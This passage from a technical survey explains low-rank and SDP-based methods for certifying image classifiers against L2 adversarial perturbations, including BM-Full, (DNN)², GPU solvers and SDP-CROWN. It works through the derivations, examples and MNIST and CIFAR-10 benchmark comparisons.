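The eigenvector of S for the negative eigenvalue gives the direction in which to leave the local solution. Here it tilts **a** and **x** the same way, with **x** moving about half as far, which is close to how the half-circle path begins. Chiu and Zhang prove, under an assumption discussed below, that once U has an extra column, such an eigenvector always gives a feasible path along which the score difference falls.

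At a = x = 1, the multipliers can be 1 and 3, which leave S with no negative eigenvalue, so the bound is exactly −0.5. If the constant in the score difference were 2.1 instead of 1.5, all these values would rise by 0.6. The classifier would then be robust with a margin of 0.1, and even the multipliers from the wrong solution would give a positive bound, 0.06, and so certify it.

### The full procedure

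For a real image, Chiu and Zhang first run PGD and use the resulting activations as the starting values, with small random tilts. They then repeat these steps:

1. Solve the rank-r problem with the general-purpose nonlinear solver Knitro, starting at a rank of at least 2.
2. Check that the result satisfies the conditions for a local solution, and stop with an error if it does not.
3. Compute the smallest eigenvalue of S. If it is zero or only slightly negative, return the corrected bound.
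4. Otherwise add a column to U, take a small step along the eigenvector's direction, and solve again from there with the old multipliers.

In their experience, a rank of 10 or less was enough to bring the duality gap down to 10⁻⁸. But a guarantee that the process ends at a global solution can require a rank of order √n (about 31 for n = 984), even if the SDP's optimal matrix has a much lower rank. Counterexamples exist at ranks only slightly below the known threshold. With a rank of order √n, the number of unknowns grows like n√n, which loses much of the saving.

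*Accelerating Low-Rank Factorization-Based Semidefinite Programming Algorithms on GPU* (Han, Lin and colleagues, 2024) cites results by Pataki and Barvinok that an SDP with m constraints has an optimal solution whose rank r satisfies r(r + 1)/2 ≤ m. For the 200-neuron classifier, which has 602 constraints, this guarantees an optimal solution of rank at most 34. The theorem does not explain why rank 10 was enough in practice, and rank 10 may not be enough for other networks. A rank that is too low only loosens the bound, since the multipliers still give a valid one.

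### The nonzero-preactivation assumption

The proofs require the multipliers to exist and be unique, which is true if the gradients of the active constraints (those that hold with equality) are linearly independent. This condition is called the linear independence constraint qualification, or LICQ. Earlier work on low-rank methods often assumed LICQ. Chiu and Zhang prove that it holds for their problem whenever every preactivation has a nonzero value and a nonzero tilt.

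They compare the condition on the values to the assumption, made when training ReLU networks by gradient descent, that the optimizer doesn't get stuck at the corner of a ReLU. This is plausible for a numerical solver, which will rarely land on exactly zero.

The condition on the tilts is more awkward, because it fails whenever the coupling matrix has rank one, which is the best possible outcome because the relaxation is then exact. In the example above, at a = −1, the constraints x ≥ 0 and x² = ax both reduce to a condition on x alone, so their gradients are parallel. The multiplier for the ReLU equation can then be any number from 3 upwards, as long as the multiplier for x ≥ 0 rises with it. Solvers stop at a finite tolerance and usually leave some tilt, which may be why this caused no reported trouble. Again, the failure affects only the guarantee of reaching the optimum.

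### Results under L2 perturbations

Chiu and Zhang tested two versions. BM solves the problem described so far, with pixel values limited to between 0 and 1. BM-Full adds preactivation bounds from the best triangle relaxation. They used the three MNIST classifiers of Salman and colleagues, which have two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Each entry gives the number of images certified out of 1,000 and the average time per image on an Apple laptop. The branch-and-bound verifier α,β-CROWN had a limit of 300 seconds.

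| Training | L2 radius | PGD upper bound | BM-Full | α,β-CROWN | Best triangle relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On adversarial examples | 1.0 | 774 | 762, 47 s | 672, 24 s | 209, 8 s |
| On adversarial examples | 1.5 | 471 | 411, 56 s | 248, 138 s | 11, 11 s |
| On a triangle-based bound | 1.0 | 755 | 730, 218 s | 641, 10 s | 411, 16 s |
| On a triangle-based bound | 1.5 | 505 | 391, 98 s | 316, 64 s | 23, 20 s |
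| Ordinary | 0.3 | 916 | 911, 128 s | 797, 23 s | 728, 8 s |
| Ordinary | 0.7 | 485 | 381, 156 s | 124, 253 s | 37, 19 s |

In the first row, BM-Full leaves 12 images undecided, compared with 102 for α,β-CROWN and 565 for the triangle relaxation. So for this network and radius, almost all of the barrier came from treating neurons separately.

The gap is much wider on the ordinarily trained network at radius 0.7, where 104 images remain undecided. BM without preactivation bounds certified only 187 images there, so adding the bounds doubled the number of certificates. The number of robust images among the 104 is unknown, since a stronger attack might break some of them.

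On the adversarially trained network, every verifier certified one handwritten "1" at radius 0.5, but only BM and BM-Full certified it at 1.0, and both still did at 1.7. At 2.0, PGD found a perturbation that made the network classify the digit as a "7", so the largest safe radius for this image is between 1.7 and 2.0.

Hardware does not explain the whole difference, although the laptop may have put α,β-CROWN at a disadvantage. α,β-CROWN is designed to process many cases in parallel, and a large GPU would have let it search more of them in 300 seconds. But on the same laptop, with L-infinity perturbations of 0.1 on the adversarially trained network, both methods certified 791 images, and α,β-CROWN took 2 seconds per image while BM-Full took 87. At 0.15, α,β-CROWN certified 535 images and BM-Full 484. On the ordinarily trained network at 0.05, BM-Full certified 267 and α,β-CROWN 238, a small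 lead compared with those under L2 perturbations. The SDP's clear advantage is specific to the L2 ball, which bound propagation has to enclose in a box.

### Why BM-Full still takes cubic time

Using a thin factor avoids storing the largest matrix, but some computations are still slow. Chiu and colleagues describe BM-Full's complexity as cubic in the number of preactivations. One reason is the linear programs for the preactivation bounds.

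On the small MNIST networks, however, most of BM-Full's time must have gone into the nonconvex problem itself rather than these programs. The best triangle relaxation, which solves all of them, took 8 to 20 seconds per image, while BM-Full took 38 to 218. The preactivation bounds also make the nonconvex problem harder. On the network trained on a triangle-based bound, at radius 1.0, BM took 29 seconds without them.

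Knitro is an interior-point solver, so like MOSEK it solves a linear system at every step. The system has about nr unknowns for U, or 9,840 at n = 984 and r = 10, plus the multipliers. The weight matrices of fully connected layers make many of its entries nonzero. If the system were dense, factoring it would take r³ times as many operations as factoring an n-by-n matrix. The speedup over the dense case in practice depends on how well the solver uses the remaining zeros.

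A rigorous final check also takes cubic time because, as in SDP-FO, it needs a full eigendecomposition. The check runs only once per rank, so it matters less than the other two steps.

Chiu and Zhang could have taken the preactivation bounds from α-CROWN, which would have avoided the linear programs but loosened the result. They could also have replaced Knitro with a first-order method that needs only products with U.

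### The same factor for the doubly nonnegative relaxation

The doubly nonnegative relaxation, which also requires every entry of the matrix to be non-negative, is often exact on tiny networks but is even larger than the 2018 SDP. In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues applied low-rank factorization to it. Their method, (DNN)², replaces the matrix with YYᵀ, where Y has only two columns, and requires the dot product of every pair of rows of Y to be non-negative.

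No feasible Y with exactly two columns can give a score difference below the true minimum. With two columns, all the vectors lie in one plane. A non-negative dot product means that two vectors are at most a right angle apart, so if this holds for every pair, a rotation can bring all the vectors into the quadrant where both coordinates are non-negative. The matrix is then completely positive, which is the condition that makes the formulation by Brown and colleagues exact.

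The rank-2 solver therefore approaches the true minimum from above, as an attack does. When its value matches the exact answer, it has found a worst case, but the match is not a proof. As with BM, any proof must come from the multipliers.

### Multipliers that are no longer unique

The non-negativity constraints make it harder to find the right multipliers. Each neuron appears in the matrix twice, as a positive part and a negative part, and on a real input at least one of the two is zero. If row i of Y is zero, its dot product with every other row is also zero, so all those constraints are active at once. The gradient of the constraint for rows i and j, with respect to row i, is row j. These gradients all lie in a plane, so at most two can be linearly independent. But for a network with ten hidden neurons, the matrix has about 30 rows, so each zero row makes dozens of constraints active.

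LICQ therefore fails, and many sets of multipliers satisfy the conditions for a local solution. Each set gives a different matrix S. The nonlinear solver returns only one set, and its S may have a negative eigenvalue even if the solution is globally optimal and another set would prove it. A negative eigenvalue therefore does not rule out global optimality, as it would if the multipliers were unique.

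Zhang and colleagues search the whole family. Given the solution Y, they look for the multipliers that

maximize λ_min(S), subject to SY = 0, the sign conditions, and a zero multiplier for every inequality that is not active.

This problem is convex because S depends linearly on the multipliers and the smallest eigenvalue is a concave function of S. If the maximum is zero or more, the solution is globally optimal for the doubly nonnegative relaxation and its value is a proved bound. If the maximum is negative, the solution is not optimal, provided the relaxation satisfies a standard regularity condition such as having a strictly feasible point. Numerical solvers meet the conditions only approximately, so Zhang and colleagues allow small violations, matching the size of those in the nonlinear solver's answer.

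The search is itself an SDP as large as the one the factorization was meant to avoid, and they solved it with an interior-point method. They present this as a way to validate the idea rather than as a necessary part of it. Any multipliers that leave S without a negative eigenvalue are enough, so a faster method could stop as soon as it found some. It might be able to stop even earlier, because the R² correction that Chiu and Zhang use would compensate for a slightly negative eigenvalue by reducing the bound slightly. Until someone builds such a method, a complete proof by (DNN)² takes at least as much work as solving the SDP directly.

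### Results on very small networks

Zhang and colleagues used random networks with weights and biases between −1 and 1. Like Brown and colleagues, they used an L-infinity box of radius 0.55 as the input set and compared the results with the exact minimum.

On 100 networks with two inputs, ten hidden neurons and one output, the rank-2 solver reached the exact minimum in 95% of cases, and the search identified each of these minima as globally optimal. The group then tested 100 networks of each shape, varying either the number of neurons in a single hidden layer or the number of hidden layers with four neurons each. The solver found the global optimum in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the shape. The bounds of the 2018 SDP became steadily looser as the networks grew.

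The search never certified a suboptimal solution. In 0.075% of cases, it ran out of time before certifying a solution that matched the exact minimum. The relaxation was exact in all but two instances. This exactness is the more important result for verification, because no multipliers can prove the true margin where the relaxation is loose. It is not known whether the relaxation remains exact this often on larger, trained networks.

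The solver started from the network's activations at the centre of the box and never raised the rank. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding columns to the factor to escape local solutions, as Chiu and Zhang do, but the theory for that step depends on LICQ and would need a new justification.

A separate timing test used networks with k inputs, k outputs and k hidden layers of k neurons, with every weight equal to 1. The rank-2 solver's time grew roughly linearly with k, while MOSEK's time for the full relaxation grew cubically, and at k = 11 MOSEK ran out of memory. That network has only 143 neurons, but splitting each neuron in two gives a matrix of about 300 rows with 45,000 non-negativity constraints, and the linear system for these would take about 16 GB. The factor clearly saves memory. The test is weak evidence about verification speed, because the input set was a single point, for which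 one pass through the network gives the answer, and the rank-2 times cover only the search for Y, not the search for a certificate.

None of these experiments used an L2 ball. The theory covers input sets with flat faces, and the argument that a rank-2 matrix cannot give a value below the true minimum relies on those faces being flat.

### Low-rank solvers on GPUs

Outside verification, low-rank solvers have become much faster. cuLoRADS, by Han and colleagues, starts with the Burer-Monteiro method, using penalties for violated constraints. Once these violations are small, it writes the matrix as UVᵀ, adds a penalty on the difference between U and V, and updates the two factors in turn. With one factor fixed, finding the other means solving a linear system, which the solver does iteratively without storing the system's matrix. Simply moving the existing CPU code to a GPU had made it slower,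 so the group redesigned how the solver stores and applies the constraints.

On an Nvidia H100, cuLoRADS solved MAXCUT relaxations with 10 million rows in between 10 seconds and a minute, and one with 170 million rows in under 160 seconds. *cuHALLaR* (Aguirre, Cifuentes and colleagues, 2025) reports a solver that was 2 to 25 times faster than cuLoRADS on many large problems. It solved a matrix completion problem with 8 million rows and about 300 million constraints in 142 seconds. When the solver reaches a poor local solution, it computes the eigenvector for the smallest eigenvalue of a dual matrix and uses it to add a column to U, much as Chiu and Zhang do. *A Low-Rank Augmented Lagrangian Frank-Wolfe-Based Method for SDPs with Unbounded Feasible Regions* (2026) extends the approach to problems where the matrix entries have no bound. Verification does not need this extension, because limits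 on the activations already bound the coupling matrix.

No published work appears to test these solvers on neural network verification. The cuHALLaR experiments cover maximum stable sets in graphs, matrix completion and phase retrieval. Boyer and colleagues cited cuLoRADS in July 2026 as a promising development for SDP verification, but ran their own experiments with MOSEK on a CPU.

Some features of cuHALLaR would suit verification. It limits the trace of the matrix to 1, and any coupling matrix with a known R² can be rescaled to meet this limit. Its dual bound subtracts the size of any negative eigenvalue, so it has the same form as the bound of Chiu and Zhang. If the eigenvalue is accurate, the solver would therefore produce a sound certificate even before it converged.

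The reported speeds are a poor guide for verification for other reasons too. Each MAXCUT constraint fixes one diagonal entry of the matrix, while each ReLU equation involves a whole row of weights. Both solvers are written for equations, so the two ReLU inequalities per neuron would each need a slack variable. Verification also requires many SDPs of moderate size instead of a single huge one. At ten seconds each, the 1,800 SDPs for 200 images would take five hours, not counting the time for preactivation bounds.

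## 2025: SDP-CROWN, one extra number per layer in place of the matrix

By 2025, SDP verifiers gave tight L2 certificates on networks of about a thousand neurons, while bound propagation ran on much larger networks but certified almost nothing on them. That July, Hong-Ming Chiu and colleagues published SDP-CROWN, which adds a small part of the SDP to bound propagation. Chiu and coauthor Richard Zhang had already written the low-rank SDP verifier BM-Full, and another coauthor, Huan Zhang, had helped develop CROWN, α-CROWN and β-CROWN.

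SDP-CROWN changes only one part of α-CROWN, the constant term of the linear bound at each layer. The new constant comes from an SDP for that layer alone. This SDP can be solved almost entirely by formula, which leaves one number per layer to optimize. The verifier therefore needs no SDP solver or coupling matrix.

### The box around the ball

Bound propagation handles the L2 ball exactly in its last step, when it minimizes a linear function of the input. But it computes the lines above and below each ReLU from the limits l and u, which describe a box. The lines must therefore hold for every combination of values in the box, including many that no allowed input can produce.

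In the simplest case, ReLUs are applied directly to n inputs that lie in a ball of radius ρ around zero. Any single input can reach −ρ or ρ if the others are zero, so the smallest box that contains the ball runs from −ρ to ρ in every coordinate. The corners of this box are √n·ρ from the centre, which is 28 times the ball's radius for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image and about 55 times for the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image. Computing better limits for each input cannot shrink the box, because the limits are already exact.

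Chiu and colleagues describe the loss in terms of the linear functions that a verifier may use as lower bounds on the score difference. A function that is a valid lower bound on the whole box is also valid on the ball, but many functions that are valid on the ball fail somewhere in the box. A verifier that could search all the functions valid on the ball would find the exact margin, because one of them is the constant function equal to the minimum score difference on the ball. The bound is loose because the verifier searches only the functions valid on the box. L-infinity perturbations cause no such loss at the input, where the allowed set is already a box.

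### One layer over a ball

Let z be the preactivations of one layer, and suppose they stay within distance r of a centre ẑ. Working down from the output, bound propagation reaches this layer with a score difference of the form c·ReLU(z) plus a constant, and it has to find a linear function below it:

c·ReLU(z) ≥ g·z + h.

α-CROWN takes both the slopes g and the offset h from the triangles. SDP-CROWN keeps g and looks for a higher h that only has to be valid on the ball. The best possible h is the minimum of c·ReLU(z) − g·z over the ball.

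To relax this problem, split each preactivation into its positive and negative parts, z = u − v, as Brown and colleagues did in their exact formulation. Since uᵢvᵢ = 0, the square of zᵢ is uᵢ² + vᵢ², and the problem becomes

minimize Σ [(cᵢ − gᵢ)uᵢ + gᵢvᵢ]

subject to Σ (uᵢ² + vᵢ²) − 2ẑ·(u − v) + ‖ẑ‖² ≤ r²,

with u and v non-negative and uᵢvᵢ = 0 for every neuron.

No product of two different neurons appears here, so the SDP doesn't need one large matrix. It needs a 3-by-3 matrix for each neuron, with rows

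(1, uᵢ, vᵢ), (uᵢ, Uᵢ, 0) and (vᵢ, 0, Vᵢ),

where Uᵢ and Vᵢ replace the squares. The neurons affect each other only through the ball constraint, which limits the sum of all the Uᵢ and Vᵢ.

Because each matrix contains a zero, it is positive semidefinite exactly when we can split the 1 in its corner into two non-negative shares, p and q, with Uᵢ ≥ uᵢ²/p and Vᵢ ≥ vᵢ²/q. A real neuron is either on or off, so one of its shares is 1 and the other is 0. The relaxation also allows a neuron to be partly on.

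For the dual, give the ball constraint a multiplier λ/2, with λ > 0. At every feasible point, subtracting λ/2 times the slack can only lower the objective, so the objective is at least

Σ [aᵢuᵢ + bᵢvᵢ + (λ/2)(Uᵢ + Vᵢ)] − (λ/2)(r² − ‖ẑ‖²),

where aᵢ = cᵢ − gᵢ − λẑᵢ and bᵢ = gᵢ + λẑᵢ. The neurons no longer share a constraint, so we can minimize each term of the sum separately. If neuron i is fully on, its term is aᵢuᵢ + λuᵢ²/2. The minimum is −aᵢ²/(2λ) if aᵢ is negative and zero otherwise. If the neuron is fully off, the same holds with bᵢ in place of aᵢ. If it is partly on, its minimum is the average of these two values, weighted by p and q, which cannot be below the lower of them. With mᵢ = min(aᵢ, bᵢ, 0), each neuron therefore contributes −mᵢ²/(2λ), and the offset is

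h(g, λ) = −½ [λ(r² − ‖ẑ‖²) + (1/λ) Σ mᵢ²].

This is the main theorem of Chiu and colleagues. It holds for all slopes g and all positive λ, so the bound remains valid, though looser, when λ is poorly chosen. Evaluating the formula takes a few operations per neuron, whereas an interior-point step takes time of order n³.

### An exact offset when the centre is zero

If ẑ = 0, the numbers mᵢ = min(cᵢ − gᵢ, gᵢ, 0) do not depend on λ. The offset is then −½(λr² + ‖m‖₂²/λ), which is highest at λ = ‖m‖₂/r, where

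h = −r‖m‖₂.

No higher offset is valid with the same slopes, because c·ReLU(z) − g·z equals −r‖m‖₂ at some point in the ball. At that point, zᵢ has absolute value r|mᵢ|/‖m‖₂ and is positive if mᵢ = cᵢ − gᵢ and negative if mᵢ = gᵢ. In both cases neuron i contributes mᵢ|zᵢ|, which is −rmᵢ²/‖m‖₂. The contributions sum to −r‖m‖₂, and the squares of the zᵢ sum to r², so the point lies on the surface of the ball.

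α-CROWN's offset for the same ball is −r‖m‖₁, the sum of the absolute values instead of the Euclidean length. Each neuron has limits −r and r. If cᵢ is positive, the lower line passes through the origin and adds nothing to the offset. If cᵢ is negative, the upper edge (zᵢ + r)/2 has slope ½ and adds rcᵢ/2, which equals rmᵢ. The triangles charge every neuron for its worst case at once, although a ball doesn't let all the neurons reach their limits together.

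The ratio of ‖m‖₁ to ‖m‖₂ is between 1 and √n. It equals √n when all the entries have the same size, and 1 when only one is nonzero, as happens if only one neuron has a negative coefficient. The gain in the offset is therefore at most √n. In one sentence of their experimental section, Chiu and colleagues write "at least" √n, which contradicts their theorem.

### From two neurons to n

Chiu and colleagues illustrate the theorem with the function

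f(x) = −ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂)

on the unit disc. The true minimum is −1.414, at x₁ = x₂ = 0.707. Both coefficients are −1, so both methods use the upper edges of the triangles, (x₁ + 1)/2 and (x₂ + 1)/2, and the slopes are g = (−½, −½). On the disc, g·x is never less than −0.707.

| | Offset h | Minimum of g·x | Lower bound on f |
|---|---|---|---|
| α-CROWN | −1 | −0.707 | −1.707 |
| SDP-CROWN | −0.707 | −0.707 | −1.414 |

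SDP-CROWN's bound is exact with the best multiplier, λ = 0.707, but the choice need not be precise. With λ = 1, the offset is −0.75 and the bound is −1.457. A bad choice can give a looser bound than the triangles do, as λ = 0.25 does with −1.832.

This is the two-neuron network from 2018 in other coordinates. Its preactivations, a + b and a − b, range over a disc of radius √2·ρ. Multiplying the bounds in the table by −√2·ρ gives 2.41ρ and 2ρ, the triangle and SDP bounds on p + q. The 2018 relaxation needed a 5-by-5 matrix to reach 2ρ.

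With n neurons, the minimum of f(x) = −Σ ReLU(xᵢ) on the unit ball is −√n, reached when every xᵢ is 1/√n. α-CROWN's offset is −n/2 and SDP-CROWN's is −√n/2. The linear part adds −√n/2 to both, so the lower bounds on f are −(n + √n)/2 and −√n. For n = 100, they are −55 and −10. If the score difference were 12 + f(x), the classifier would have a robustness margin of 2. SDP-CROWN would prove the full margin, while α-CROWN would give a lower bound of −43. SDP-CROWN improves the offset by a factor of √n = 10 but the bound on f by a factor of only 5.5, because α-CROWN already minimized the linear part over the ball itself.

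### Away from zero

In a real network, the centre ẑ holds the preactivations of the unperturbed image, which are rarely zero. The proof of exactness does not apply when they are nonzero, and Chiu and colleagues give no formula for the gain in that case.

The new offset can be worse than the old one. For a single neuron with c = −1, ẑ = 0.5 and r = 1, z runs from −0.5 to 1.5, and the triangle's upper edge gives the slope g = −0.75 and the offset −0.375. In one dimension a ball is an interval, so the triangle loses no information and this offset is exact. With the same slope, SDP-CROWN's best offset is −0.4375, at λ = 0.5. Like the full SDP, SDP-CROWN improves on the triangle's offset only when it treats many neurons together.

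Both offsets are valid for the same slopes, so a verifier can compute both and keep the higher one. A theorem in the appendix combines them by adding the upper edge of every triangle to the one-layer SDP, which recovers −0.375 in the example. This requires one multiplier per neuron in addition to the one for the layer.

On trained networks, the gain from sharing the ball outweighed this loss. For three of the networks in their main comparison, Chiu and colleagues averaged the offsets over all layers and 90 score differences (ten images with nine wrong classes each). SDP-CROWN's average was consistently higher than α-CROWN's. On the two convolutional networks, only α-CROWN's average fell steeply as the radius grew.

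### Carrying the ball through the layers

The theorem needs a ball around the preactivations of every hidden layer, but the problem specifies only the ball of inputs. SDP-CROWN gets the other balls from the product of the layer norms, the simplest Lipschitz bound. The preactivations of layer k stay within

rₖ = ‖Wₖ‖₂ · … · ‖W₁‖₂ · ρ

of their values on the unperturbed image. The norms can be computed once per network, and the centres take one forward pass. The appendix prints a formula for the centre that multiplies the weight matrices without applying the ReLUs between them. A ball around that point might not contain the true preactivations, so an implementation should use the activations of the actual network.

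The whole procedure for one score difference is:

```
run the network on x̂ and store the preactivations ẑₖ of each hidden layer
rₖ ← ‖Wₖ‖₂ · … · ‖W₁‖₂ · ρ for each hidden layer k
compute limits l and u for every hidden neuron by bound propagation

repeat 300 times:
    c ← coefficients of the score difference in the last hidden layer
    d ← its constant term
    for each hidden layer k, from the last to the first:
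        g ← α-CROWN's slopes for c, given l, u and the current α
        d ← d + g·bₖ + h(g, λₖ), with centre ẑₖ and radius rₖ
        c ← Wₖᵀg
    bound ← c·x̂ − ρ‖c‖₂ + d
    change every α and λₖ by one gradient step that raises the bound

return the highest bound found      (a certificate if positive)
```

Apart from the balls in the first two lines, SDP-CROWN differs from α-CROWN only in using h(g, λₖ) instead of the offset from the triangles. For a network with six hidden layers, this adds six numbers to the search for each score difference.

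The appendix works through a small example with two hidden layers. Near the point (1, 1), the network computes −|x₁ − x₂|, whose minimum over the disc of radius 1 around that point is −1.414. SDP-CROWN returns exactly this value, while bound propagation returns −2. This comparison overstates the benefit of the new offset, because bound propagation used limits of ±2 from interval arithmetic for x₁ − x₂, which only reaches ±1.414 on the disc. When bound propagation computes the limits itself, as α-CROWN does in practice, they are exact here and its final bound is also −1.414. The disc with p and q gives a fairer comparison, because the triangles give a loose bound there even with exact limits.

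A more serious problem is that a weight matrix usually maps a ball to a tilted ellipsoid. In an example from Chiu and colleagues, a weight matrix with rows (0.5, 0.5) and (1.5, −0.5) maps the unit disc to an ellipse with semi-axes of 1.62 and 0.62. SDP-CROWN replaces this ellipse with a disc of radius 1.62, which is 2.6 times too wide along the short axis. The excess can multiply from layer to layer, as it does when Lipschitz bounds are multiplied.

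The appendix therefore extends the theorem to axis-aligned ellipsoids, which give each neuron its own width but still cannot tilt. For this matrix, the proposed rule gives half-widths of 0.85 and 1.90. The first neuron can reach at most 0.71, so its bound is much tighter than the disc's, while the second neuron's is slightly looser.

### Nine networks under L2 perturbations

Chiu and colleagues compared SDP-CROWN with methods of every kind on the first 200 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10. α-CROWN and SDP-CROWN each took 300 gradient steps. Three branch-and-bound verifiers, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS, had a time limit of 300 seconds. GCP-CROWN and BICCOS also add cutting planes, which are linear inequalities that every real input satisfies but that remove part of the relaxation. The group gave the solver that finds these cuts the true L2 ball instead of the box, so the cuts could reflect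 the ball's shape.

The table gives verified accuracies and SDP-CROWN's average time per image. "Branching" is the best result of the three branch-and-bound verifiers, and "layer norms" is the certificate from multiplying the norms of the weight matrices. The neuron counts include inputs and outputs.

| Network | Neurons | L2 radius | PGD upper bound | SDP-CROWN | α-CROWN | Branching | Layer norms |
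|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 994 | 1.0 | 54% | 32.5%, 2.5 s | 1.5% | 41% | 29% |
| MNIST, ConvSmall | 5,598 | 0.3 | 84.5% | 81.5%, 12 s | 0% | 19.5% | 77.5% |
| MNIST, ConvLarge | 48,858 | 0.3 | 84% | 79.5%, 88 s | 0% | 0% | 77% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A | 9,326 | 24/255 | 55.5% | 49%, 12 s | 7.5% | 20% | 39% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B | 15,876 | 24/255 | 59.5% | 49.5%, 16 s | 0% | 3% | 33% |
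| CIFAR-10, CNN-C | 5,650 | 24/255 | 47% | 42.5%, 10 s | 24.5% | 36% | 36.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ConvSmall | 7,934 | 24/255 | 52.5% | 43.5%, 9 s | 6% | 18% | 33% |
| CIFAR-10, ConvDeep | 9,838 | 24/255 | 50.5% | 46%, 25 s | 22.5% | 31.5% | 39.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ConvLarge | 65,546 | 8/255 | 72.5% | 63.5%, 73 s | 2.5% | 6% | 47.5% |

The last row is the main result. This network has four convolutional layers, three fully connected layers and 2.47 million parameters. α-CROWN certified five of the 200 images, taking 47 seconds per image. Adding branching and cuts raised the total to 12 but took almost 300 seconds per image. SDP-CROWN certified 127 at 73 seconds per image, leaving 18 that it could not certify and the attack could not break. At that rate, all 200 images take about four hours, compared with the seven years estimated earlier for an interior-point solver.

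Multiplying the layer norms gives the crudest Lipschitz bound, yet it certified 95 images on this network and took about one second of computation for the whole network. It beat α-CROWN on all nine networks and the branch-and-bound verifiers on eight of them. It tracks the Euclidean length of the perturbation from one layer to the next instead of enclosing anything in a box, and these networks have small norms. SDP-CROWN uses the same norms for its balls.

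For this reason, the improvement over the layer norms is a better measure of what SDP-CROWN adds than the improvement over α-CROWN. It is only 2.5 to 4 percentage points on the three MNIST networks, but 6 to 16.5 points on CIFAR-10, where it is largest on the two biggest networks, CNN-B and ConvLarge.

SDP-CROWN took between 0.7 and 3.2 times as long as α-CROWN, depending on the network. The extra work is modest, but the paper's word "negligible" understates it for networks such as CNN-A, where the time rose from 3.8 to 12 seconds.

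### Against the full SDP and LipSDP

The slower methods finished on only some of the networks:

| Network | SDP-CROWN | LipSDP | Best triangle relaxation | BM-Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 32.5% | 30.5%, 62 s | 9%, 75 s | 53%, 0.3 h |
| MNIST, ConvSmall | 81.5% | 78.5%, 0.9 h | 10%, 0.6 h | – |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A | 49% | 39%, 1.7 h | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-C | 42.5% | 38.5%, 1 h | 24.5%, 0.3 h | – |
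| CIFAR-10, ConvSmall | 43.5% | 33.5%, 1.2 h | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, ConvDeep | 46% | 39.5%, 1.9 h | – | – |

LipSDP's times are for one computation per network, while the other times are per image. LipSDP could handle the two MNIST networks and CNN-C whole, but the group had to split the other three networks into two-layer pieces.

LipSDP improved on the plain product of layer norms by at most two percentage points, and not at all on CNN-A and ConvDeep. This is probably because the group had trained the networks to keep their layer norms small, so the product was already a fairly good bound and LipSDP had little room to improve on it.

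On CNN-C, the best triangle relaxation took 0.3 hours per image and certified the same number of images as α-CROWN, which took six seconds. The triangle relaxation used exact limits for every neuron, but this did not compensate for treating the neurons separately.

On the fully connected MNIST network, BM-Full certified 106 images. SDP-CROWN certified 65, fewer than any of the three branch-and-bound verifiers. This direct comparison doesn't support the claim in Chiu and colleagues' abstract that SDP-CROWN's tightness approaches that of SDP methods. On the larger networks, SDP-CROWN comes close to the PGD upper bound, which is good evidence of tightness there, but how many images a full SDP would have certified on them is unknown.

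SDP-CROWN makes several simplifications. It relaxes one layer at a time and passes only a linear function to the layer below, while the coupling matrix also holds the products between neighbouring layers. It takes its slopes from the triangles instead of choosing them for the ball, and its balls cover the most-stretched direction of every layer. BM-Full also had the tightest preactivation limits that triangles can give. The comparison does not show how much each of these differences mattered. The radius of 1.0 was also more than three times that on the other MNIST networks, and all of these losses grow with the radius. BM-Full did better but took over 400 times as long.

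A later result casts some doubt on the 53% figure. In their November 2026 paper, Chiu and colleagues repeated the comparison on the same nine networks at the same radii. SDP-CROWN's verified accuracy was unchanged on eight of them and half a point lower on ConvDeep. But on the fully connected MNIST network, the PGD upper bound fell from 54% to 50.5%, probably because the attack was stronger. If both experiments used the same images and weights, at most 101 images can be robust, so at least five of BM-Full's 106 certificates must be wrong. Numerical tolerances in the solver or an undocumented difference between the experiments could explain the discrepancy, which Chiu and colleagues do not discuss.

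### Networks retrained for the test

The main limitation of these results is that Chiu and colleagues retrained every network to make it easier to certify. They took each network's design from earlier papers and trained it in the ordinary way. They then trained a new network of the same design from scratch to reproduce the first one's outputs, using a loss that also penalized the norms of its weight matrices.

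The target Lipschitz constant was 1, and most of the networks came close. In the 2026 paper, Chiu and colleagues list the product of the layer norms for each of the nine networks. Eight of the products lie between 0.79 and 1.53, and the product for the large CIFAR-10 network is 5.13.

The group trained the networks this way because otherwise the certificates might be empty and the methods impossible to compare. But the training lowered accuracy considerably. The retrained small convolutional MNIST network classifies 87.5% of images correctly, while an ordinarily trained network of the same design reaches 98.5%. For the CNN-A design on CIFAR-10, the figures are 62% and 80.5%.

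The certified radii on CIFAR-10 are also small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of length 8/255 can change one colour value by 8 of its 255 steps, or all 3,072 values by about a seventh of a step each.

Someone who is free to choose and train the network has better options for L2 robustness. LipNeXt, trained without extra images, reaches 73.2% verified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.14, while SDP-CROWN reaches 63.5% at a radius of 0.03. However, LipNeXt has about a hundred times as many parameters as the network SDP-CROWN verified.

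A verifier like SDP-CROWN is most useful for a network that someone else has trained for another purpose, but the 2025 experiments included no such network. Ordinary training leaves the layer norms large. If their product is 500, a perturbation of length 0.1 becomes a ball of radius 50 at the output, so on such networks SDP-CROWN fails to certify many more images that are in fact robust.

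## November 2026: keeping the shape of the ball on ordinarily trained networks

In November 2026, Chiu and colleagues published affine-image SDP-CROWN, a successor to SDP-CROWN for networks with large layer norms. When a weight matrix turns a ball into another shape, the method keeps that exact shape instead of enclosing it in a simpler one.

### Geometric loss and functional loss

Chiu and colleagues trace the slack in bound propagation to two sources. Geometric loss comes from replacing the true set of preactivations with a larger, simpler set. Functional loss comes from choosing the linear lower bound from a family that may not contain the best one for that set.

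α-CROWN suffers only from geometric loss, because it works with a box. With the right slopes, its lines reach the exact minimum of c·ReLU(z) over that box.

SDP-CROWN suffers from both. Its geometric loss comes from enclosing each tilted ellipsoid in a ball or, in the extended version, an axis-aligned ellipsoid. If we rescale each neuron by its half-width in the enclosure, the enclosure is too wide in the tilted ellipsoid's narrowest direction by a factor equal to the rescaled matrix's condition number (the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value).

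For the matrix with rows (0.5, 0.5) and (1.5, −0.5) from the last section, this factor is 1.62. In a real network it can be infinite. The first layer of the small convolutional MNIST network maps 784 pixels to 3,136 preactivations, so the image of the ball has at most 784 dimensions in a 3,136-dimensional space, but the enclosing ellipsoid has some thickness in every direction.

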